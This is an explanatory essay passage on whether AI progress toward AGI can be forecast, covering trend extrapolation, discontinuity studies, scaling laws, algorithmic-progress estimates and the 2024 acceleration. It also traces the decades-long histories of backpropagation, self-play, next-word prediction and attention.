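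Davidson accepts this, describing his results as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". The model is still useful because it shows what else a person must believe to hold a given forecast. For example, someone might claim that the chance of AGI by 2032 is below 0.1%. In the calendar-year version of Davidson's model, the chance over those six years is that low only if the first-trial probability was below about 1/5,900. Someone who based the claim on seventy years of failure would therefore have had to expect in 1956 that AGI would probably take nearly six thousand years. Those failures alone don't justify so low a number, though other evidence might, such as detailed knowledge of what current systems can't do.

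The objection is stronger against using the models alone when better information exists. When Leo Szilard lost hope in his chain-reaction patent in December 1938, he had been searching for about five years, so Lindy's law would have predicted a median of five more. Anyone who had heard the news about uranium from Berlin would no longer have needed the formula.

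## Whether many small advances make progress predictable

An insurance company can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Many AI forecasters reason similarly, accepting that individual discoveries arrive irregularly but arguing that AI improves through so many small advances that the total follows a curve they can extend. Forecasters call this method trend extrapolation.

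### Why adding up advances smooths progress

Suppose small advances arrive at random, averaging 100 a year, and each makes training 1% more efficient. The number in a given year will typically differ from 100 by about 10, the square root of 100, so a year's progress is usually within about 10% of the average. If progress instead came from large advances that averaged one a year, the typical deviation would be 100%, and more than a third of years would bring no progress.

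The advances may also differ in size. Suppose that progress over a decade comes from several kinds of advance, that each kind arrives at random once a decade on average, and that *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are their shares of the expected progress. The standard deviation of the total, as a fraction of its average, is

√(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …).

This gives 10% for 100 equal shares. It gives 70% if one kind of advance supplies 70% of the expected progress and thirty others supply 1% each, so the thirty small advances do almost nothing to make the total predictable.

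Averaging also works badly when advances depend on the same input, such as a growing supply of chips, because a shortage slows all of them at once.

Many measures of progress also track the best system so far, which is a maximum and not a sum. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile cut the minimum time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that a jump like this can happen even if rockets improve steadily, because they don't affect the record until they can cross an ocean. A forecaster who only extended the trend in aircraft speeds would have missed the jump, but could plausibly have predicted it by also watching rockets.

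### Jumps in past technologies

Grace was reporting on AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), a project to find out how often technologies depart from their trends. It measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and the trend adds two units a year. If the next record, five years later, is 800 units, the gain equals 100 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

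AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. Another 53 events caused smaller or less clear jumps. On average, the large, clear jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common in technology in general.

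Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. AlexNet, the network that set off the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend was based on only two earlier years of contest results. A breakthrough can therefore matter enormously without causing a large jump when it first appears.

A discontinuity, or sudden jump in progress, may change how fast progress goes afterwards. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After the discovery of a new class of ceramics in the 1980s, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

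The size of a jump depends on the measure and on the curve the researcher extends. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but they brought no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people can make real jumps disappear by choosing a convenient measure, and that the important fact about the atom bomb was that physics allowed it at all. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which fits the earlier ships better.

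AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, though it treats the question as open. One argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple method, so finding it would bring most of the gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and that large jumps are rare anyway. But this reply relies on an early, incomplete count of such jumps. After the fuller count in 2020, Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

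### What scaling laws predict

The most predictable part of AI progress is the gain from using more computation. A scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 gives a model's error as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

Here *L* is the average error in predicting the next fragment of text, *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the network, and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. If α were 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of parameters by ten would halve the middle term.

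Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a company that knows its computing budget can estimate the model's error before training starts. The computation used to train notable models has also grown steadily, by about a factor of four a year.

But the formula predicts errors on text, not when a model will be able to fix a bug or prove a theorem. The fit can also be wrong. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law implied that companies should spend most of any extra computation on bigger models and comparatively little on more data. The DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. OpenAI's curve had fitted small models well but was wrong about large ones, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments.

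### Where the algorithmic gains came from

The trend in better algorithms is harder to extend. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. By this estimate, better algorithms improved models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more computation would have. The computation actually used grew about a millionfold over the same period.

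"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the transformer was equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in computation. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, that is about 20% of the algorithmic progress, or nearly two years' worth. This seems to favour the averaging argument, because most of the progress came from other advances. However, the paper's formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant exponential rate, so it can't be used to determine whether the other 80% came from a thousand small improvements or three large ones.

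In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues swapped individual components of a small modern transformer for older ones and measured how much extra computation the model needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped, so while multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design called the LSTM, all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

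They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended these curves to the computation budgets of 2023 and got the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
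|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes in the estimate | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

With these shares, the square-root formula gives a spread of about 74%, compared with 10% for 100 equal advances. If the breakdown is right, something other than averaging made algorithmic progress smooth, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest it was computation. The transformer was a single discovery in 2017, but it became more valuable every year as companies trained bigger models, so steadily growing budgets produced smooth progress from one irregular event.

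A curve like this can mislead forecasters. The same series of ever-larger recent models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve when compared with ordinary transformers. The curve based on LSTMs could therefore keep rising even if nobody discovered anything new, and it would flatten if computation stopped growing.

The 72% is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The total is also lower than Ho and colleagues' 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and some of the difference may come from better training data, which the experiments didn't test. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and attributes most of the gain to the data, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. If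 companies improved their data through many rounds of collecting and filtering, the averaging argument would be stronger than it appears from the table. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten.

### The acceleration of 2024

Even a smooth curve is only useful to a forecaster if its slope lasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tests whether it did, using four measures:

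- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark with unusually tight limits.

Combining benchmarks requires a common scale. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Fitting this formula to all the answers at once places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

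Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Score at time *t* | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break between them | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises slowly |
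| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ, with *p* above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | *a* + *b* exp(*ct*) | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged each curve by its predictions. It fitted the curves to data from the earliest models, measured their error on later models, added one more observation, and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

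Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models worked best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their trend was two to three times as steep as that of other models. But on any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well. The choice of curve matters for AGI forecasts because a straight line and a hyperbola can give similar predictions for the next six months but very different ones for the next five years.

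On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Companies have worked hard on both, and progress in other work, such as advising a client or managing a project, may not have sped up nearly as much.

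The label "reasoning model" covers several changes made within a few months of each other. Companies let models use more computation when answering, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out intermediate steps. Epoch AI can't say how much each change contributed, and some may last longer than others. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training computation gets a fiftyfold increase that it can't repeat. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, therefore predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) had raised the same possibility and expected growth in training computation to slow by around 2029.

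METR's measurements showed no slowdown by the spring of 2026. Globaia reports that the time horizon reached roughly 17 hours in April, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Globaia also reports METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled.

### What a forecaster could have seen in early 2024

At the end of February 2024, the best score on the ECI was 126.6, only 0.8 points above GPT-4's score from nearly a year before. A forecaster extending only that year's trend would have expected about 127 by December. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the longer-run rate before April 2024 at about 8 points a year, which would have led to a forecast of 133. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.3 that December, about fourteen months ahead of the faster trend.

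Fourteen months is a small discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. The lasting change was a steeper slope of about 15 points a year.

METR's time horizons show a similar break. METR calculates that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. At the slowest of these rates, the horizon would have grown from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to 1.9 hours by November 2025. The best model that month had a horizon of about 5.3 hours, with a range of 2.8 to 12.2, roughly ten months ahead of the old trend. Part of the apparent speed comes from METR's choice of tasks. With its previous set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

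These calculations give the forecaster an unfair advantage, because neither measure existed in early 2024. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a range of 114.6 to 132.7 on the ECI, so the flat year before the break may have been partly noise. The same page dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first well-known reasoning model, and the acceleration in the time horizon to October. Either something besides reasoning models contributed, or the method can't date the change precisely. The method assumes a single sharp break, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual.

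Extending the old curve could not have revealed the break, because no reasoning model had been released and there was no data from which to fit a new trend. People inside the companies had better information. Before those models came out, Dwarkesh Patel reported in *Will scaling work* that almost all the researchers he talked to at the big laboratories were "quite confident" of getting self-play to work. In self-play, a model makes its own attempts at problems, judges them, and learns from the better ones. This resembles the reinforcement learning that later produced reasoning models, so an attentive outsider could have known that a new source of progress was likely. But the researchers wouldn't give Patel details, and he had no way to estimate the new rate of progress from their confidence.

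### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth and sudden progress

The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 about whether curves like these will continue until AGI. Christiano expects mostly smooth but accelerating progress. In 2018 he made this precise by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His main reason is that weaker versions of a valuable technology usually come first. If a cheap change would make AI far more useful, competing companies should find and exploit it before it can cause a huge jump.

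AI Impacts gives a similar argument about guns. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might therefore jump without a jump in value for money.

Yudkowsky thinks that arguments from smooth trends explain the past better than they predict the future, because people choose the smooth measure after they know what happened. He also expects thresholds at which a small, steady improvement produces a sudden change in the result, such as when AI becomes good enough to improve itself. A nuclear chain reaction has a threshold of this kind. It depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. After fifty generations, a thousand neutrons become about 5 if *k* is 0.9 and about 117,000 if *k* is 1.1.

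Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed, and settled on the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI did reach it, which should move an undecided observer somewhat towards Yudkowsky, since he had thought it at least twice as likely. But a factor of two is weak evidence about a disagreement this broad, and neither man had thought gold likely.

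The acceleration of 2024 doesn't settle the argument either. The trend suddenly became two to three times as steep, which counts against extending a straight line. But a lead of about a year over the old trend is tiny compared with the jumps Yudkowsky has in mind, and Christiano always expected progress to speed up.

### If current methods stall

Scott Alexander thinks extrapolating from past progress may work even if language models can't reach AGI. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that when old methods stopped turning extra computation into better results, new ones allowed scaling to continue. If language models stall, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try proposals they already have, after which progress would resume from where it stopped.

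The companies have far more money and computation than any earlier generation of researchers, but they may not be able to tell quickly which proposal works. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, and that some ideas might even make small models worse. A company might therefore have to risk several very large training runs to find a proposal that works, and it might not have one.

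Other technologies have stalled for much longer than a few months. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858 after about a month, and it took eight years to get another working one, mostly because support was lacking. Shipbuilders took forty years to surpass the *Great Eastern* on many measures. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Weak demand probably explains much of the delay in the last two cases, and demand for better AI is strong, so these are poor guides to how long a stall in AI would last. They still show that rapid progress doesn't guarantee another advance soon afterward.

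The length of a possible stall mainly affects the late part of a forecast. Suppose that extending the curve puts AGI four years away, with a 40% chance that current methods stall first. The median is four years however long a stall lasts, because there is a 60% chance of no stall. If every stall lasts six months, AGI is certain within four and a half years. If the wait for a new method instead follows Lindy's law, with the nine-year median that Alexander calculated for an idea as important as the transformer, the chance of AGI reaches 90% only after 31 years.

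## Deep learning ideas that returned after decades

If language models stall, the length of the stall depends partly on whether the idea that would end it already exists. Scott Alexander, who expects a short stall, assumes that it does. The history of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) gives this assumption some support, because most of the main ideas behind current models are decades older than the systems that made them famous.

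### Trainable networks

In 1957 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, an artificial neuron that learns from its mistakes. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. After each example, the learning rule changes every weight:

new weight = old weight + (correct output − actual output) × input.

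If the perceptron outputs 0 when it should output 1, the learning rule raises the weights on the active inputs, so the total will be higher next time. Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, the rule will find such a set after a limited number of mistakes.

For some very simple tasks, no such weights exist. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and bias *b*, the four possible inputs require

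*b* ≤ 0, *w*₁ + *b* > 0, *w*₂ + *b* > 0, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, but adding the first and the last gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0, which is a contradiction.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The proofs covered networks with a single trainable layer, but *Chapter 3*, a university course's timeline of the field, notes that many readers took them to apply to neural networks in general. A network can compute exclusive-or if it has two extra units between the input and the output, which researchers call a hidden layer. One unit switches on if at least one input is 1, the other switches on only if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first.

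The obstacle was training the hidden layer. Rosenblatt's rule needs the correct output for each unit it trains, and nobody knew what the correct output of a hidden unit was. He usually wired the first layer at random, left it fixed and trained only the second. In a 1962 book, according to the online history *backstory of backpropagation*, he also tried using rules of thumb to pass error signals from the output back to the hidden units. The method became unstable unless the first layer learned much more slowly than the second. Olazaran (1993), a sociologist who studied the controversy over perceptrons, calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", a part of a technology that lags behind and holds up the rest.

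In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a method for training deep networks by adding one layer at a time, and by 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has written extensively about the field's neglected pioneers and counts himself among them, reviews this work in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). He finds it surprising in hindsight that a later book about single-layer networks discouraged people from studying neural networks.

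### Backpropagation

Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute how much the final error would change if a hidden unit's output changed slightly, so training doesn't require knowing the unit's correct output.

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit passes on positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into 0. Suppose the input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 3. The hidden unit then outputs 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the network outputs 3. If the correct answer is 5 and the error is half the square of the difference, the error is ½ × (3 − 5)² = 2. The calculation then runs backwards:

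- The error changes with the output at a rate of 3 − 5 = −2.
- The output changes with the second weight at a rate of 1, so the error changes with that weight at −2 × 1 = −2.
- The output changes with the hidden unit at a rate of 3, so the error changes with the hidden unit at −2 × 3 = −6.
- The hidden unit changes with the first weight at a rate of 2, so the error changes with that weight at −6 × 2 = −12.

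Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.62 and the second from 3 to 3.02. The network now outputs 3.74, and its error has fallen from 2 to 0.79.

In a larger network, the method would reuse the −6 for every weight leading into that hidden unit. Because of this reuse, one backward pass takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, however many weights there are, whereas testing each weight separately would take one run per weight.

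Backpropagation doesn't work with Rosenblatt's units. Their output jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, and the products in the chain would all be zero. This may be one reason none of the first neural network researchers found the method. *backstory of backpropagation* ranks this reason second, after bad luck, and explains that researchers at the time thought real neurons were all-or-nothing devices.

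Engineers were much closer. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 worked out how to improve a controlled process, such as a flight, by calculating backwards from its end. Stuart Dreyfus simplified their derivation in 1962. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) treats training a neural network as a standard problem of the same type. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, described the efficient general version in a thesis on how rounding errors build up in a calculation, without mentioning neural networks.

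Paul Werbos developed backpropagation for neural networks in 1971, discussed it in his 1974 doctoral thesis and struggled for years to publish it. David Rumelhart reinvented it in 1982. It reached a wide audience through a 1986 *Nature* paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The mathematical technique behind it has appeared in so many fields that *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls it "perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature".

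Even then, success at scale took another 26 years. By the late 1980s researchers had found that adding more hidden layers rarely helped, and in 1991 Sepp Hochreiter explained why. The backward calculation multiplies the error signal by the slope of a unit at every layer, and the S-shaped units of the time had a slope of at most 0.25. With weights near 1, at most about a millionth of the signal remains after ten layers.

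Few people kept working on deep networks after this. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton says the environment was "fairly hostile until quite recently", and that it helped to have funding for small meetings where researchers could share unpublished ideas.

AlexNet ended that isolation. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered it in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network had eight trained layers and about 60 million weights, and it trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five or six days. The correct category was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

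AlexNet's design was mostly old. It slid small sets of weights across the image to detect the same pattern anywhere, as Kunihiko Fukushima had proposed in 1979, and Yann LeCun had trained such a network with backpropagation in 1989. Its units were the simple type in the worked example above, whose slope is 1 for positive totals, so they don't shrink the error signal. The new parts were a huge set of labelled photographs from the internet and the graphics chips that Krizhevsky programmed to train the network.

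### Who deserves the credit

Hinton won the Honda Prize in 2019, and Honda's announcement credited him with inventing backpropagation, among other things. According to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), Schmidhuber responded with a 6,300-word critique. He accepted that Hinton had made significant contributions but said that Honda was crediting him with other people's inventions and that Hinton's best-known papers had left out essential earlier work. Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that Rumelhart had found it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and Rumelhart hadn't known the history when they first published. He claimed instead to have clearly shown that networks could use it to learn useful internal representations, and said that this had made it popular.

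Schmidhuber had already proposed in 2015 that the inventor should get credit for the invention and the populariser for popularising it, and that anyone who reinvents something should say so after learning about the earlier work. Hinton's description of his own role fits this rule well, so the two largely agree about who did what, but they disagree about whether Hinton and his colleagues corrected the record early and often enough.

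*backstory of backpropagation* divides the credit differently, separating who had an idea first from whose work others built on. Linnainmaa was first, but neural network researchers didn't learn the method from him. Most later work descends from Rumelhart's paper, and Werbos has some claim to both kinds of credit.

Schmidhuber's history also makes AlexNet look less sudden. Deep networks had been winning pattern-recognition contests since 2009, and his own group had trained large networks on graphics chips by 2010. AlexNet mattered because it won a large contest by a wide margin, which persuaded most computer vision researchers to change methods.

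### Learning from self-play

In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program that had learned to play draughts. It scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as which side had more pieces. It also looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach. Because the later score was usually more reliable, the program adjusted its weights to bring the immediate score closer to the later one. One copy learned while playing against another copy with fixed weights, and if the learner won, the other copy adopted the learner's weights. Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of play, the program played better than he did.

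In 1988 Richard Sutton published a general theory of this approach, temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction moves part of the way towards the next one. If *V* is the estimated chance of winning and α is the step size,

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + α × (*V*(next) − *V*(now)).

Suppose a program estimates a 60% chance of winning, makes a move and then estimates 70%. With a learning rate α of 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 61%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. The program can therefore learn from every move without a teacher.

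Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined this rule with a neural network and backpropagation in TD-Gammon, which he introduced in 1992. After about 1.5 million games of backgammon against itself, a later version played almost as well as the best humans. Researchers tried the same approach on chess and Go, with much weaker results. One proposed explanation was that backgammon's dice push a program into many different positions, whereas a program playing a game without dice can keep repeating the same mistakes.

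DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games in 2017. Its network estimates who will win and which moves are promising, and a search uses these estimates to look ahead. Training then adjusts the network to favour the moves the search selected, which is similar to Samuel's method of correcting a quick evaluation with a deeper search. AlphaZero also used about 5,000 specialised processors to generate games, and it played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours.

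Reasoning models use a related idea without an opponent. OpenAI hasn't published its full training method for o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in January 2025. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. In DeepSeek's experiment, this raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The method builds on one that Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, published in 1992.

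In 1992, reinforcement learning couldn't have worked on the kind of problems DeepSeek used it for, because a network that starts from random weights would almost never produce a correct solution, leaving no successes to reinforce. DeepSeek started with a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text, so some of its attempts were right from the beginning.

### Predicting the next symbol

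In 1948, Claude Shannon, an American mathematician at Bell Laboratories, treated English as a sequence in which each symbol's probability depends on the ones before it. He produced imitation English by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous one. The results were grammatical for a few words at a time but made no sense overall. His approach had a precedent in 1913, when the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov counted how vowels and consonants follow each other in a poem by Pushkin.

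Shannon also showed how to measure the quality of such predictions. If a predictor gives the symbol that actually comes next a probability *p*, it pays a penalty of

−log₂ *p*

bits. A probability of ½ costs 1 bit, and guessing blindly among 26 letters and a space costs 4.75. In 1951 Shannon asked people to guess a text letter by letter and estimated that a good predictor with 100 letters of context would pay between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The error *L* in the scaling laws is the same kind of average, in slightly different units.

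For decades engineers predicted the next word in a text by counting how often word sequences occurred, mainly for tasks such as speech recognition. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, and most of them never appear in any collection of text. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal published a neural network that avoids this problem by learning a list of numbers for each word, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. A network trained on many examples of "the cat slept" will then also assign a reasonable probability to "the dog slept", even if that phrase never appeared in its training text.

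In 2018, OpenAI applied the same training goal to a transformer in its first GPT model. GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion parameters and could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples.

More text alone would not have been enough. In 2007, Google researchers built a language model by counting word sequences in up to two trillion words of text, several times as much as GPT-3 trained on. The model improved machine translation but had nothing like GPT-3's abilities.

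### Attention

The transformer's central mechanism lets a model decide, for each word, which other words matter most. In the early 1990s Schmidhuber described something very similar. One network, with ordinary "slow" weights, learns to change the "fast" weights of a second network while it reads its input. For each item, the slow network produces two lists of numbers, a key **k** and a value **v**, and stores the pair by adding their products to a table **W**:

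**W** ← **W** + **v** **k**ᵀ.

A third list, the query **q**, retrieves what the table contains. Multiplying **W** by **q** gives the sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query:

**Wq** = Σ **v**ⱼ (**k**ⱼ · **q**).

For example, suppose the network stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 8 under the key (0, 1). The query (1, 0) returns 5, and the query (0.5, 0.5) returns 6.5, a mixture of the two. A third key would have to overlap with at least one of the first two, so retrieving its value would also return part of another stored value.

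A transformer keeps every key and value instead of merging them into one table. It also turns the matches into shares that add up to 1:

share of item *j* = exp(**k**ⱼ · **q**) / Σ exp(**k**ᵢ · **q**).

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) show in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that the transformer's attention formula becomes the fast-weight formula without softmax, the step that takes the exponential of each attention score and divides by the total so that the shares add up to 1. Some efficient "linear" transformers replace the exponential with a simpler function, and they differ from the fast-weight networks of the early 1990s only in keeping the division.

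The modern version of attention came from machine translation. Around 2014, a typical neural translator compressed the whole source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, then wrote the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* that the fixed length was a bottleneck, so they let the translator search the source sentence for relevant words each time it wrote a new one.

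Their system still read one word after another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed this sequential reading and kept the attention. Their transformer beat the best previous English-to-German results by more than 2 points on BLEU, which scores a translation by comparing it with human ones, and took much less time to train. It can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length.

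Schmidhuber regards his networks as early transformers. Schlag and colleagues are more careful and claim an exact equivalence only for linear transformers, which most large language models do not use. They also cite earlier proposals for connections that change quickly, including Christoph von der Malsburg's in 1981 and Jerome Feldman's in 1982. They say that in 1991 a network learned for the first time to program the fast weights of another. They credit a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others with pointing out the connection between fast weights and attention. Bahdanau's paper was already two years old by then, so researchers seem to have reinvented the idea rather than taken it from the original work.

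### Whether the missing idea is already in print

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, thinks the pattern will continue. In the *John Carmack* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded in August 2022, he said that the important steps to AGI probably all have clear antecedents in the existing literature, and that fewer than six key insights are missing, each simple enough to fit on the back of an envelope. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* the following year, he said that some work from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s had failed only because it lacked scale, as researchers had tested their ideas on one-megahertz computers.

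Carmack also thinks today's researchers are unlikely to look there. The leading companies hire from the same pool of people and can copy each other's results within months. In Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), he said the field was still "dominated by fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs".

He argues from biology that the insights are simple. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, and he estimates that only about 40 megabytes of it concerns the brain, so a program for general intelligence could be short. This is plausible, but a short program can be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one.

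Carmack gave a 60% chance of "signs of life" by 2030, meaning a being on a computer that most people would recognise as intelligent and conscious, but not yet one with a large economic effect. If six insights were missing in 2022 and researchers had to find them in order, they would need to find one about every 15 months for the chance to reach 60% under a gamma distribution. Alexander's list of landmarks has four since 2010, or about one every four years. Carmack could still be right if his insights are smaller than those landmarks, if people can find several at once, or if old papers shorten the search.

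The five histories give mixed evidence on that last possibility. Self-play and text prediction never disappeared, and later researchers knew about Samuel's and Shannon's work. Backpropagation and attention had neglected antecedents, but the people who made these ideas succeed rediscovered them independently. Carmack's claim could therefore be true without helping anyone reach AGI sooner, because people may recognise an old paper as the answer only after they have worked it out themselves.

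### Whether computation was the bottleneck

Sutton (2019) draws a different conclusion from the same history in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps only at first. General methods that can use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually outperform these programs by a large margin. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, he thinks researchers should choose the methods that will benefit most from having more of it.

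Computers in 1989 were too slow for anyone to prove the value of deep networks on AlexNet's scale, however good their ideas were. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A late-1980s workstation performing a million operations a second would have needed about 16,000 years, and a supercomputer of the period performing two billion a second would have needed about eight.

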